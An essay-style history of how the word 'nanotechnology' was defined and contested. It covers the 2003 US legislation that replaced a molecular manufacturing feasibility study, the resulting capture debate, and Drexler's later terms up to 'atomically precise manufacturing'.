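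### A study changes its subject

In 2003 Congress had a chance to find out who was right. The *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003* began as a House bill in February. In April the president of the Foresight Institute testified at a hearing on the social effects of nanotechnology. On May 1, the House Committee on Science adopted, without a recorded vote, an amendment by David Wu, a Democrat from Oregon. The amendment required the National Academy of Sciences to study whether people could manufacture materials and devices "at the molecular scale."

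The committee's text included a provision headed "Study on molecular manufacturing." The study would describe the current state of the technology, identify the main barriers and review relevant research. It would then try to reach a consensus on whether molecular manufacturing was feasible and, if it was, estimate when it might become commercial and recommend a research agenda. The House passed the bill on May 7 by 405 to 19, according to NIH.

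The Senate was working on its own bill. The version its commerce committee reported in September defined nanotechnology much as Drexler did, but included no such study. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) listed the missing study among the differences between the bills, noting that the House wanted studies where the Senate wanted two research centers.

President Bush signed the compromise on December 3. The U.S. Congress's *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003) restored the feasibility study, but as a "Study on Molecular Self-Assembly."

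| Text | What "nanotechnology" means | Feasibility study |
|---|---|---|
| House bill, May 2003 | Science and engineering aimed at creating materials, devices and systems at the atomic and molecular level | Molecular manufacturing |
| Senate bill, September 2003 | The ability to work "atom-by-atom" to create large structures with a new molecular organization | None |
| Final act, December 2003 | Science and technology for understanding, measuring, manipulating and manufacturing at the atomic, molecular and supramolecular levels | Molecular self-assembly |

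Self-assembly, the process behind DNA origami, needs no machine to place the molecules, and chemists had been using it for years. Lovy wrote in NanoBot (2003) that the government was about to study whether self-assembly was possible, even though people had already done it.

Tim Harper and Paul Holister, who wrote the industry newsletter *TNT Weekly*, at first assumed that politicians had confused self-assembly with assemblers. In a later issue, they wrote that even skeptics had seemed happy to let Drexler's supporters make their case once and for all. When they learned more, they called the deletion a farce.

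The bill texts are also evidence against a drafting error. The House bill called for a separate safety study, whose list of topics included the "distribution of molecular manufacturing development." The final act kept the study and most of the list but dropped that item. Whoever revised the bill therefore removed the phrase "molecular manufacturing" in two places. They left "self-replicating nanoscale machines or devices" at the top of the list, so Congress asked for advice on how to develop such machines responsibly without asking whether anyone could build them.

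### Who asked for the change?

Suspicion fell on the NanoBusiness Alliance, a trade association for nanotechnology companies. According to The New Atlantis (2004), an Alliance official told a reporter that the group had approached the staff of Senator John McCain, who chaired the commerce committee, to have the study removed. The Alliance's president, Mark Modzelewski, mocked the idea that "some devious cabal" had pulled the study from the bill. But he also defended its removal, saying in remarks quoted in the Foresight Institute's *NanoBusiness Alliance spokesman attacks MNT* that neither legitimate scientists nor Congress had any interest in "playing with Drexler's futuristic sci-fi notions."

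*The New Atlantis* wanted the study restored, and it was reporting an official's remark secondhand. Still, the Alliance had a clear motive and influence on the bill. Government Executive's *New science bill resolves key House, Senate disputes* (2003) described the Alliance in July as the chief proponent of a clearinghouse for commercial information, and the final act created one. The Alliance very probably asked for the deletion, but it is not clear whether McCain's staff cut the study because of that request or would have cut it anyway.

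Some members of Congress seem not to have noticed what they had given up. On November 20, the day the House approved the final version, Michael Burgess, a Republican from Texas, spoke of moving "from an age of miniaturization to an age of self-replication." *The New Atlantis* took this as a sign that politicians were paying for Drexler's vision, regardless of how the agencies spent the money. One excited speech can't show that about all of Congress, but Burgess at least had not accepted Smalley's boundary.

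Nanotechnology Now's *Molecular Nanotechnology* (2003) urged readers to ask their representatives for a proper feasibility study, but Congress never added one. Congress later changed the reviews from every three years to every four, and it has left the study of "molecular self-assembly" in the US Code.

None of the three texts in the table gives a range in nanometers, and all three definitions would cover molecular manufacturing. The government excluded it through what it chose to study and fund. The Foresight Institute counted about two dozen presentations at the NNI's 2003 conference and said that none dealt with molecular manufacturing and that direct federal spending on the subject was zero. The Institute was a party to the dispute, but nobody on the other side claimed to be funding such work.

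### The 2006 review

The study was due by June 2005 and came out in 2006, as part of the National Research Council's *A Matter of Size*. Smalley had died in October 2005. The council's *Statement of Task* repeated the act's wording, so the committee was assigned to study self-assembly.

The committee found self-assembly feasible for making simple materials and devices, but unlikely to be enough for complicated ones, because the chance of an error grows with the number of parts. It then went beyond its assignment and examined Drexler's proposal, which it called "site-specific chemistry for large-scale manufacturing."

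The committee said that people could make theoretical calculations about such systems, but could not yet reliably predict their range of reactions, error rates, speed or energy efficiency. It also said that nobody could tell which line of research was most likely to lead to systems that far outperformed living cells. It did not call the proposal impossible, and it recommended that the government fund researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations that were linked to the theoretical models and could guide the long-term vision.

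The committee claimed less than either side had. It didn't support Smalley's claim that an assembler "cannot be built," and it thought nobody was in a position to know whether synthetic steps could be as reliable as the switching in a digital computer, as Drexler had written. The House bill would have required a date and a research agenda if molecular manufacturing proved feasible. The committee gave no date, and its advice on research favored people with laboratories, which Drexler did not have.

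## Whether the word was captured

In 2004, soon after Congress had dropped the study of molecular manufacturing, Drexler accused the leaders of American nanotechnology of borrowing the word's prestige and then trying to exclude the idea that had earned it. In *Nanotechnology: From Feynman to Funding*, he wrote that specialists from many fields had broadened "nanotechnology" to cover any technology with nanoscale features, which let them "infuse unrelated research with the Feynman mystique." He wrote that they formed a "funding coalition," whose leaders then tried to narrow the word again to exclude molecular manufacturing, which he called "the Feynman vision."

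The charge of capture combines four claims:

1. The manufacturing definition was the established meaning of "nanotechnology."
2. Other people adopted the word for its prestige and the money it attracted.
3. They deliberately excluded its earlier meaning.
4. Molecular manufacturing lost support because of this exclusion, and not because it was technically difficult.

The claim about lost support goes further than Drexler's abstract, where he complains of confusion in public discussion. The main defenders of the claim were Adam Keiper, an editor of *The New Atlantis*, and J. Storrs Hall, whom the Foresight Institute appointed president in early 2009.

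### Was Drexler's meaning the established one?

Hall wrote in the Foresight Institute's *Parricide* that for a decade after *Engines of Creation* the word had "no other meaning, in the public mind or anywhere else." He was wrong about "anywhere else," because Taniguchi had used the word in 1974, and by 1987 British engineers had defined it by size, independently of Drexler.

Hall was closer to the truth about how the public understood the word, at least in the United States. Garfinkel attacked the idea in 1990, but he too described nanotechnology as machines that would build things one atom at a time. Jones, who has argued against Drexler's designs for years, writes that the word's wide use is "undoubtedly due to" Drexler.

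But that public was small at first. The philosophers Joachim Schummer and Davis Baird recalled in 2004 that the term had been "almost unknown" some fifteen years earlier, and that people would have classed molecular manufacturing as synthetic chemistry or materials science. That was about 1989, three years after *Engines*. Drexler's meaning was the best known, but a chemist who began using the word in the mid-1990s may not have been displacing any meaning her colleagues used.

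Drexler's appeal to Feynman is weaker. Feynman never used the word in his 1959 lecture, and Keiper, in an article excerpted in Physics Today's *Richard Feynman, the futurists and the nanotechnology initiative* (2010), wrote that the scientific literature almost entirely ignored the lecture until the 1980s. (The magazine's editors added that they had referred to it in 1979.)

Commenting on a 2010 post by Keiper at The New Atlantis, Jones said that Feynman had offered a loosely linked set of ideas, not a coherent vision. One was a billion tiny factories working at once, which resembles Drexler's proposal. Another was to make materials in layers of precisely controlled thickness. Manufacturers of white LEDs and solid-state lasers now do this, so they too could claim to be carrying out Feynman's vision.

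### Did others want the word for its prestige and money?

In June 2003 Drexler told a reporter that "nanotechnology" had become "little more than a marketing term." People outside his circle also described broad uses of the word. The same article, *"Nano" a Gigantic Label*, quotes Mark Ratner, who had written an introductory book on nanotechnology, as saying that scientists were using the name to dress up research in small-scale chemistry, biology and materials science. An official of the National Science Foundation told Congress that photography was a "relatively old" kind of nanotechnology, according to Keiper's *The Nanotechnology Revolution* (2003).

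Hall made a more general argument in the Foresight Institute's *The nanotechnology we were promised*. Dexter Johnson, who covered nanotechnology for the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, had suggested that without the word, the money might not exist or might have gone to quite different purposes. Hall asked why valuable research would have gone unfunded under another name. If agencies would have paid anyway, he argued, scientists had no need for a word bound to raise false hopes; otherwise, they were profiting from the word's reputation.

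A shared name also lets physicists, chemists and engineers ask for money together, a use Hall left out. But they could have used a plainer name for that. McCray reports that when Neal Lane praised the field to a House subcommittee in 1998, he called it "nanoscale science and engineering." The choice of "nanotechnology" for the national program suggests that its advocates wanted the more exciting word, or at least didn't object to it.

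Grodal found, though, that the futurists themselves at first helped widen the field, so outsiders did not simply take the word. MIT Technology Review described one of the Foresight Institute's own conferences as a meeting of two cultures, where the utopian talk clearly annoyed some researchers but there was "little mudslinging." Hall wrote that the basic science the NNI supported deserved its funding, and that molecular manufacturing should have received some too.

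### Did they exclude the older meaning on purpose?

An official of the NanoBusiness Alliance admitted that the group had asked Senate staff to remove the molecular manufacturing study from the 2003 bill. The New Atlantis reported that in early 2004 the Alliance's president, Mark Modzelewski, sent insulting emails to Glenn Reynolds, a law professor who supported Drexler, comparing Reynolds's arguments to a drunk's belief that bugs were crawling under his skin.

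The Foresight Institute says that Smalley called Drexler's idea impossible because he feared that Joy's warnings would threaten government funding. This is an opponent's guess at his motives, but Jones, who had no wish to help Drexler's case, also writes that fears about the more radical visions were "a strong stimulus" for mainstream scientists to argue in public that Drexler's nanotechnology was impossible.

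A scientist can have a selfish reason for saying something and still believe it. Philip Ball's *Nanotechnology in fact and fiction* quotes George Whitesides, a leading chemist at Harvard, calling atom-by-atom assemblers "less the solution of a problem than the hope for a miracle." Keiper himself thought that many critics didn't know the subject because it fell between disciplines, and if so, they believed what they were saying.

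The leaders of the supposed coalition also disagreed with one another. In 2004, the year of Drexler's accusation, Mihail Roco's forecast for the field still ended with molecular systems, including devices designed atom by atom. The evidence of deliberate exclusion is strong against Smalley and the Alliance, but much weaker against the officials who ran the initiative.

### Was money the obstacle?

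In January 2010 Keiper wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that no federal research money had gone to Drexler's kind of nanotechnology, "not even toward the basic exploratory experiments" that the National Research Council had called for in 2006. The New Atlantis reprinted the passage. Hall thought a tenth of one percent of the NNI's budget, or a million dollars out of the billion a year he had in mind, would have paid for a thorough feasibility study. In his reply to Johnson, he wrote that molecular manufacturing had been "actively excluded," not just overlooked.

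Johnson answered Keiper in IEEE Spectrum's *Is a Lack of Government Funding Holding Back Molecular Nanotechnology?* He was willing to believe the stories of backroom politics, but doubted that a lack of funds explained the lack of experiments. Philip Moriarty, a physicist working in Britain, had found funding for his experiments. Ralph Merkle and Robert Freitas, two of the leading advocates, had meanwhile kept publishing enormous theoretical works. Even in the middle of a financial crisis, Google and NASA were paying for a Singularity University to teach people about the possible results of such technology. Johnson suggested that the advocates follow Moriarty's example by winning a grant, getting some results and using them to impress the government.

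Singularity University is a poor comparison. Someone who pays for lectures about the future gets an audience right away and doesn't need to believe that any particular reaction will work. Moriarty's grant is better evidence, because it shows that at least one funder would pay for relevant experiments. But Moriarty was an established experimenter, and Drexler had no laboratory. One grant is also little evidence of how many other applicants would have succeeded.

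Jones raised a bigger problem for Keiper in his comments at The New Atlantis, estimating that only a quarter to a third of the world's nanotechnology research took place in the United States. In China, Korea and Japan, he wrote, the American quarrel "just isn't relevant," and people were following the technology where it led. If American politics had been the main obstacle, researchers elsewhere should have got much further. Many foreign programs started after the NNI and may have copied its priorities, but Japan and Britain had begun theirs years earlier.

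The technical difficulties were also real. Keiper conceded in 2003 that nobody knew how to make an assembler. Jones argued that Drexler had drawn the wrong lesson from cells, because their molecular machines work in water, where physics at the nanometer scale is very different from that of ordinary machinery. Cells are therefore weak evidence that gears and conveyor belts will work at that size. Jones added that chemistry with microscope tips had so far proved harder and less useful than expected.

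In the same reply, Hall imagined what could have been done with a billion dollars a year from 1989, using a scheme from Feynman's lecture. Engineers would build a set of machine tools at a quarter of normal size, use those to build a second set a quarter the size of the first, and so on. In 1960 Feynman had given a prize for an electric motor with a radius of 195 micrometers. Drexler's *Nanosystems* includes a motor with a radius of 195 nanometers, a thousand times smaller. Five reductions by a factor of four would cover that difference, since together they give a factor of 1,024. Over 20 years, the engineers would have four years for each reduction. A billion dollars a year would pay for a thousand teams of about five people.

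Hall put the chance of reaching nanometer-scale machinery by 2009 at 50% or better. This was a guess, and nobody had shown that even one of the reductions would take only four years. He explained that even if the engineers had finished only three of the five, the money would have bought lathes and robot arms that were useful in themselves, at a scale where a motor is smaller than a human cell.

Yet this was a very different route from the protein engineering Drexler had started with. According to Hall, the field's promises went unfulfilled mainly because "there really hasn't been a plan at all." If advocates had received a large grant in 2000, they would first have had to agree on how to spend it, which a feasibility study could have helped them do.

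Technical difficulty and lack of money also reinforced each other. Agencies were reluctant to pay for work that most chemists thought hopeless, and without money few people could do experiments that might have changed the chemists' minds. But losing the word can't have been the main cause, because molecular manufacturing had no federal program in the 1990s either, when American journalists still mostly used "nanotechnology" in Drexler's sense. The exclusion did deprive its advocates of the 2003 study, and probably of some of the experiments that the National Research Council later recommended.

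### A political project more than a field

Jones objects to the story that visionaries lost their word to less ambitious scientists, because he thinks it treats those scientists as far too united. In his view, nanotechnology was "a socio-political project" that political and cultural forces largely imposed on scientists from outside, and it never became a scientific field.

Jones points out that the sciences involved were well developed before governments took an interest, and that each kept its own heroes and history. Materials scientists, for instance, could look back to Arthur von Hippel, who was promoting "molecular engineering" by the late 1950s. Jones saw no sign that these sciences were merging into one.

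He also describes a change in who paid for research. Large companies with little competition had once supported adventurous physics and chemistry in their own laboratories. The breakup of AT&T's telephone monopoly in 1984 began the slow decline of Bell Labs, and a hostile takeover bid in 1991 set off changes that ended the corporate laboratories of ICI, a British chemical company. Policymakers came to rely more on universities, patents and start-up companies. Nanotechnology suited this arrangement well, and people could promote it to investors and ministers without taking a position on Drexler's ideas.

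Jones says these are personal observations, not a systematic study, and that he took sides in the debates himself. "Imposed" is also too strong for the United States, where Roco and Smalley campaigned for the program. But his account explains why the size definition spread so easily in countries where hardly anyone was arguing about assemblers. It also weakens scientists' authority over the word. If nanotechnology was a political project, deciding what belonged in it was partly a political choice, and Smalley's Nobel Prize in chemistry gave him no special right to make that choice.

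### Who has a claim to a word?

According to a passage quoted in the Foresight Institute's *A brief history of nanotechnology*, the dispute was ultimately about definitions and "who had the authority to speak on behalf of 'nanotechnology.'" People might claim that authority because they coined the word, made it famous, use it as most others do, or know the subject best.

Coining a word gives a person very little control over how others use it. If the coiner's meaning were the only correct one, "nanotechnology" would mean what Taniguchi meant by it, and both Drexler and the NNI would be misusing it. The astronomer Fred Hoyle coined "big bang" for a theory he rejected, and the theory's supporters adopted the name.

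Making a word famous is a better basis for a complaint, and Hall used it. The title of *Parricide* comes from the story of a man who murders his parents and then asks the court for mercy because he is an orphan. Hall argued that scientists had gained money, attention and good students by using a word that reminded people of Drexler's promises, and had then disowned the promises. He told them to stop using the word or, preferably, to keep the promises.

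This complaint is fair to make about scientists who knowingly benefited from the confusion, but less so about those who used the word in its engineering sense and explained what they meant. Drexler also wasn't alone in making the word attractive. Jones notes that the popular picture of a tiny submarine in the blood drew on science fiction older than *Engines*, and that the IBM letters had great symbolic power.

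Majority use determines what a word means, so a dictionary that gave only Drexler's definition today would mislead its readers. But it doesn't show that the majority acquired the word fairly, and in 2003 which meaning was more common depended on who was counted. Most working scientists defined nanotechnology by size, while some of the politicians who funded them were still talking about self-replication.

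The case for expert authority comes from the philosopher Hilary Putnam. In *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975), he described a "division of linguistic labor." Most people who wear gold rings can't test whether the metal is gold, so they rely on the few who can. Putnam said he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still referred to elms because other people in his community knew the difference.

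On Putnam's view, a member of Congress could vote for nanotechnology with only a vague or mistaken picture of it, and the word would still refer to whatever the experts used it for. By 2003 most of the relevant experts used the size definition, so Putnam's theory seems to support the NNI's use of the word.

But Putnam's experts recognize something that already exists. A jeweler can compare a ring with known gold, whereas nobody had a sample of molecular manufacturing. A chemist could measure the grains in a powder or calculate whether a reaction would work, but neither result would settle whether the powder or the reaction was nanotechnology. It was also unclear which experts people should defer to, since Drexler's readers would have deferred to Drexler.

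Putnam's Twin Earth example fits the case better. He imagined a planet where people use "water" for a liquid that looks and tastes like ours but has a different chemical formula. He concluded that neither group is mistaken, because the word has a different meaning on each planet. Drexler's readers and precision engineers likewise use "nanotechnology" in different senses, and neither group is wrong. But if a Twin Earth merchant sold his liquid on Earth as "water," his customers would have reason to complain, even though he was using the word correctly in his own language, because they would not be getting what they call water.

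Charles Stevenson's idea of a *persuasive definition* helps explain that complaint. In an essay the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy dates to 1938, he used the term for a definition that gives a familiar word a new descriptive meaning while leaving its emotional force much the same. Andrew Aberdein's *Persuasive Definition* (1997) borrows an example from the novelist Aldous Huxley, who joked that brewers' trade papers praised "true temperance," meaning a bottle of claret with every meal and three double whiskies after dinner.

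Aberdein doesn't think all such definitions are dishonest. He asks whether the speaker makes the new meaning clear and justifies it. When an argument depends on the definition, the speaker should also explain why the new meaning belongs to the old word "rather than to some neologism."

The NNI did reasonably well on clarity, because it published its definition. Its officials could also reply that engineers had been using a similar meaning for years. The publicity was worse, because a brochure about "shaping the world atom by atom" encouraged readers to expect Drexler's kind of control, though most of the research the initiative would support didn't involve such control. The officials also had a plainer name available, "nanoscale science and engineering."

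Drexler's phrase "the Feynman vision" has the same fault. It lends Feynman's prestige to molecular manufacturing, although Feynman's lecture contained many other ideas and Drexler had begun working out his own proposal before he heard of it. In his comments to Keiper, Jones said that telling the history this way made Drexler seem less original than he was.

### A plot or a side effect

CNRS's *Definition (4): Persuasive Definition* quotes Stevenson as writing that people use persuasive definitions "consciously or unconsciously." The NNI's choice of word could therefore have misled people without anyone intending it. Saying that the word was captured is a stronger claim, because capture requires a motive.

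Works in Progress' *Nanotechnology's spring* (2022) describes the change almost as a bait and switch. The initiative's planners wrote that the essence of nanotechnology was working "atom by atom," but once the program began, it redefined the field by size. The essay says this may be because officials were frightened by talk of grey goo, or because people who worked on powders and nanotubes rushed to relabel their products when the money arrived. Hall calls the second explanation the "Machiavelli Effect."

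The dates don't fit the idea that officials switched to the size definition only after the money arrived. The National Institutes of Health had posted that definition by June 2000, months before Congress approved the first budget. Officials used grander language mostly when they addressed the public, and during the same period they used the size definition to decide which research counted as nanotechnology.

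*How Does a Grand Challenge Become Displaced?* (Grodal and O'Mahony, 2017), a study by two organizational researchers, suggests how the original goal could have disappeared without anyone plotting against it. The study followed five communities that took up the goal of molecular manufacturing between 1986 and 2005. It concluded that the strategies that brought in such different supporters also helped replace the goal with less ambitious ones. For example, an advocate might win a chemist's support by telling her that her nanotubes are a step toward molecular machines. If a hundred others join for similar reasons, then when the money is divided, nearly everyone will be working on a step rather than on the machines themselves.

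By 2004 the United States had a large program named after nanotechnology and no money in it for what Drexler had meant by the word. The evidence that anyone intended this is much more uneven. Evidence from the 1990s mostly shows people seeking funds for their own research, sometimes with the futurists' help, and nobody seems to have produced a document in which they planned to take the word and then expel Drexler. In 2003 an industry group did try to keep his idea out, and Smalley told him in print that it could never work. "Capture" is therefore a fair description of what happened in 2003, but not of the decade in which the word's meaning changed.

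## Drexler's replacement names, up to "atomically precise manufacturing"

Drexler began trying other names about ten years before he gave up the old one. In 1990 he was still asking people to keep to the original meaning of "nanotechnology," but in 1991 the Foresight Institute's glossary already had entries for "molecular nanotechnology" and "molecular manufacturing." "Zettatechnology" followed in 2003, "productive nanosystems" in 2005 and "atomically precise manufacturing" (APM) by 2007, though Drexler didn't make APM the focus of a book until 2013.

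These names all refer to roughly the same technology, which combines atomic precision, control over where molecules react, molecular machines and useful output. Two or three words can't describe all four features, so each name covers only some of them, and a definition has to supply the rest.

### "Molecular nanotechnology" and "molecular manufacturing"

Supporters used "molecular nanotechnology," often shortened to MNT, to set Drexler's idea apart from fine powders and ever smaller chips. But "molecular" doesn't exclude much. A chemist who makes molecules a few nanometers across could fairly call her work molecular nanotechnology, and the name doesn't suggest a machine.

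"Molecular manufacturing" drops the prefix "nano-" and names an activity. Drexler wrote in 2003 that he had used the term since the early 1990s for "large-scale mechanosynthesis based on positional control of chemically reactive molecules." The word "manufacturing" implies making goods in quantity, which nobody can do with a single microscope tip. But a reader new to the subject might take the phrase to mean ordinary chemical production, such as making aspirin.

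At first people used "molecular nanotechnology" and "molecular manufacturing" for the same thing. *Nanotechnology: from Feynman to the grand challenge of molecular manufacturing*, a 2004 article in an IEEE magazine, treats them as synonyms. By 2015 the two names had taken on different meanings. An Open Philanthropy review published that year, which also appeared on GiveWell's site, linked "molecular nanotechnology" to the tiny mobile assemblers of *Engines of Creation* and "molecular manufacturing" to the factories of *Nanosystems*.

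"Molecular manufacturing" was the more successful of the two. It gave its name to the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing and appeared in the House version of the 2003 nanotechnology bill. But Congress then removed the phrase, and it became a liability. In a letter for the twentieth-anniversary edition of *Engines* in 2006, Drexler wrote that the term had been "a taboo subject for a decade" in the United States. The institute took in $2,194 in 2013.

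The name "molecular manufacturing" also didn't stop people from confusing the factories with the free-floating assemblers. In 2004 Britain's Royal Society dismissed molecular manufacturing, saying it had seen no evidence in the peer-reviewed literature that such machines were possible. Open Philanthropy's staff thought the relevant pages were mostly about the assemblers. If they were right, the Society rejected the factories by name while mostly discussing the assemblers.

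### "Zettatechnology," or counting the parts

Drexler proposed the name "zettatechnology" in October 2003, in a background paper for the Royal Society's working group. "Nanotechnology" refers to the size of the parts, so anyone whose parts are small enough can claim the name. Drexler suggested naming his technology after the number of parts instead. The metric prefix "zetta-" means 10^21, or a sextillion, and Drexler estimated that a product large enough to see and handle would typically contain about that many distinct, designed parts. He noted that all the transistors ever made had not yet totaled a sextillion.

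The name doesn't specify a size for the parts, but their number implies one. A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 x 10^25 atoms, so dividing it into 10^21 parts gives each about 50,000 atoms. In diamond, that many atoms would form a cube six to seven nanometers on a side. If the parts were a micrometer across, the same kilogram would hold only about 3 x 10^14 of them, far too few for the name to apply.

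The word "designed" matters as much as the number. A kilogram of titanium dioxide powder with grains seven nanometers across would also contain about 10^21 grains, but nobody designs each grain or decides where it goes, so a sunscreen company could not have claimed to practice zettatechnology. The name would have suited small products less well. A medical device the size of a human cell could be an advanced product of molecular manufacturing and still have only a few billion seven-nanometer parts.

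In the same paper Drexler accepted the broad use of "nanotechnology." He thought it natural to follow general usage and apply the word to any technology with significant nanoscale features. He also saw an advantage in this, because if ordinary computer chips counted as nanotechnology, nobody could sensibly fear nanotechnology as a whole. Scientists would not have had to give up anything, and people could say that advanced nanotechnologies might one day make zettatechnology possible, using the broad name for the field and the narrow one for the goal.

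Hardly anyone took up "zettatechnology," and Drexler himself went back to "molecular manufacturing" in his letters to Smalley that December and in the 2006 letter. A new reader has to know a rare prefix and then find out what it counts. The name also has the same weakness as "nanotechnology," because its metric prefix gives a quantity but doesn't describe a process.

### "Productive nanosystems" and the 2007 roadmap

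The next name was "productive nanosystems." In June 2005 the Foresight Institute, by then called the Foresight Nanotech Institute, announced a "Technology Roadmap for Productive Nanosystems." It was working with Battelle, a nonprofit that manages several US national laboratories. According to *Foresight Nanotech Institute Launches Nanotechnology Roadmap* (2005), the planners hoped to reach governments, companies and investors as well as researchers.

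"Productive" describes systems that make things, unlike particles and coatings that do nothing further once they are in a product. The term also let advocates point to a working example, the ribosome, which is a nanoscale system that makes precise molecules from a set of instructions. Every living cell contains many ribosomes, so skeptics could still doubt that engineers would be able to extend such systems very far, but not that they existed.

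Three national laboratories hosted workshops for the project. Its steering committee included well-known chemists such as Paul Alivisatos, Charles Lieber and Fraser Stoddart, and Richard Jones, one of Drexler's most persistent critics, also took part. Drexler (2007), in *Nanotechnology roadmap published*, called the project the first broad effort to explore how researchers could extend existing laboratory techniques, step by step, toward more advanced atomically precise products. The people Drexler worked with had changed considerably since his exchange with Smalley four years earlier.

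But Drexler and his co-editors were already abandoning the name when the document came out. Battelle and Foresight Nanotech Institute's *Productive Nanosystems* (2007) has the name on its title page, but its list of abbreviations gives "productive nanosystem" as an "obsolete form." The replacement was "atomically precise productive nanosystem," or APPN. When Foresight sent the roadmap to its members the following January, the name changed again, to "atomically precise manufacturing," in Peterson's (2008) *Nanotechnology Roadmap for Atomically Precise Manufacturing Now Available*.

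Atomically precise manufacturing (APM) was one of several related terms in the roadmap. The broadest, atomically precise technology, meant any technology that uses atomically precise structures of substantial complexity. APM meant any manufacturing technology that can make atomically precise structures, components and devices "under programmable control." APPN, the only one of the three terms that required the machines themselves to be tiny, meant a nanoscale system that performs APM.

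The roadmap's definition of APM was therefore much broader than the manufacturing definition of nanotechnology. The editors, who included Drexler, wrote that two kinds of APM were already in use. Researchers were patterning crystal surfaces with microscope tips, and biotechnologists were using the molecular machinery of cells. The editors' table of APM capabilities ranges from a surface pattern of about a hundred atoms, made one at a time, to a one-kilogram product with about 10^26 atoms, which they placed 15 to 30 or more years away.

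They also declined to say how precise or complex a structure had to be. They wrote that a specific arrangement of 10,000 atoms with a few defects would count and a flawless water molecule would not, with a gray area between the two. They proposed to treat size, complexity and the number of defects as measures of progress instead of requirements. That was sensible in a research plan, which doesn't need an exact boundary for APM. It was less helpful to a funding agency that had to decide whose work to pay for, and one agency adopted the definition within a few years.

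### *Radical Abundance*, 2013

In *Radical Abundance*, Drexler (2013) made APM his main term. McCray quotes a two-part definition from the book's opening pages, which requires both "manufacturing using machinery based on nanoscale devices" and "products built with atomic precision." The first part excludes the laboratory microscopes that the 2007 definition had included, because a table-sized microscope is not machinery based on nanoscale devices. The second part excludes ordinary computer chips. Drexler had earlier helped to define APM broadly, but he now gave it a meaning close to that of "nanotechnology" in his earlier books.

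McCray reports that Drexler complained in the book that the old word had become too political and that people applied it too vaguely. Drexler made the second point himself on a visit to the Netherlands that September. According to the University of Groningen's *The solution to all our problems* (2013), he said that "nanotechnology" had become "too broad and flexible" and that its many uses took attention away from "what it is really about."

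Reviewers paid more attention to the word's bad reputation. A reviewer for the libertarian Foundation for Economic Education wrote that Drexler avoided "nanotechnology" because hype and bureaucratic mismanagement had tainted it. The programmer John Walker wrote on his website, Fourmilab, that Drexler was conceding the word to people who lived on federal grants and was attempting "a fundamental reset."

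Vagueness and a bad reputation are different problems. The word "chemical", for example, is vague and frightens some shoppers, but a clearer definition would not make them less afraid, and a friendlier word might be just as vague. Replacing "nanotechnology" could help Drexler with both problems, so it is hard to tell how much each mattered to him.

McCray thought Drexler's reputation explained much of the change in name. In November 2013 he compared Drexler to prominent Communist Party members who fall from favor, vanish and are later politically rehabilitated. Drexler had been at Oxford since 2011, and McCray asked what could be "more Establishment" than that. Drexler was also giving public talks and writing for *The Guardian*. In McCray's view the new name suited this return, because "manufacturing" suggests industry and industry suggests jobs. He called it "a good strategy," but noted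 that APM was at its core still Drexler's earlier program of building things atom by atom.

The dates partly support this reading, since Drexler's return to public attention coincided with his book. But the roadmap had used "atomically precise manufacturing" in 2007, four years before he went to Oxford, so he did not invent the term for his return. McCray, who wrote after what he called a first skim of the book, also agreed that the new term was much more precise. Drexler may have chosen it both because it was clearer and because it made a better impression.

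The 2018 blog post *Book Review* raised a more personal objection. The reviewer had expected "some sort of mea culpa" for the tiny robots of *Engines* and an explanation of what that book got wrong, but found Drexler dismissing nanobots "with eye rolling." McCray made a similar point in passing, that Drexler's own writings had done much to make the word "nanotechnology" political.

This may be a fair complaint about the 2013 book, but Drexler had already discussed the subject in print. In the 2006 letter he wrote that in *Engines* he had pictured molecular manufacturing with "replicating assemblers," and that further study had shown this approach to be needlessly complex and inefficient. Ideas from the book had then spread into films and video games and, he wrote, "taken on a life of their own." He was admitting an engineering mistake, but he accepted little blame for the confusion, which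 he traced to "a misreading" of his book. Readers had exaggerated the self-copying machines, but the machines were in the book. Someone who read only *Radical Abundance* might conclude that journalists and novelists had made them up.

### Four meanings of APM

Within a few years of the book, people were using APM in several ways. Open Philanthropy used it much as Drexler did. In its 2015 review, it described APM as a proposed technology that would use very small parts to assemble common materials into large objects with atomic precision, guided by a data file. It counted nanotubes, DNA origami and scanning tunneling microscopes as nanotechnology but not as APM.

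The narrower term let them set aside almost everything the National Nanotechnology Initiative (NNI) was funding. They were looking for technologies that might cause a global catastrophe, and they knew of arguments that APM could do so but of none about other kinds of nanotechnology. They still found the concept imprecise, because Drexler's account of it included fast computers, strong materials and efficient motors as well as a way of making things.

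A researcher on the technology's risks later tried to fix this by dividing APM into stages. "Core APM" is any system of precise nanoscale machinery, including the ribosome, that mechanically assembles small molecules into useful, precise products. "Complex APM" has stiff parts, works in a vacuum at high speed and passes its output to larger and larger assembly machines. "Consequential APM" can also make a wide range of high-performance products for $1,000 a kilogram or less, and each kilogram of its machinery can produce a kilogram of goods in three days or less.

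The last of these has a numerical test, which the manufacturing definition never had. Its speed requirement is modest, since Drexler projected in *Nanosystems* that a factory would make a kilogram about 26 times faster. The division also makes disagreements easier to locate. The same researcher thought complex APM had about an even chance of being physically possible and, if it was, put the chance of consequential APM between 10% and 50%. Without these labels, a critic and a supporter arguing about "APM" might not notice that they agreed about ribosomes and disagreed only about prices.

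The US Department of Energy used the term most broadly, although the official in charge had long supported the idea. David Forrest had known Drexler and Christine Peterson since his student days at MIT, according to the Foresight Institute, and had contributed to the 2007 roadmap. He joined the department's Advanced Manufacturing Office in October 2012. His slides for a workshop in Berkeley, *Integrated Nanosystems for Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (Forrest, 2015), copy the roadmap's definition word for word.

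Forrest's case for the technology was that it could save energy. Materials without defects could be much stronger, so vehicles could be up to 90% lighter, and he estimated that the United States might save 50 quadrillion British thermal units a year, roughly half of all the energy it used. (The first item on his list of things to do was a detailed analysis to check that number.)

He also listed objections he had heard. Some people said that industry already had APM in atomic layer deposition, which chip makers use to build up very thin films. Others said that silicon crystals were already atomically perfect. Makers of powders and chips could once have said much the same about nanotechnology. Forrest replied that condensing a material from a vapor, a liquid or a solution can't produce atomically precise structures. But the roadmap's wording did little to exclude these cases, since a chip maker,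 for example, does program the machine that deposits the film.

On December 22, 2016, the department invited proposals for APM research. *A Milestone for Funding of Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2017), from the company Zyvex Labs, celebrated this as the first time a US agency had offered money explicitly to develop APM. It also praised the department's new definition of APM as "unflinching". Under that definition, "every atom is at its specified location" and the product has no defects or impurities.

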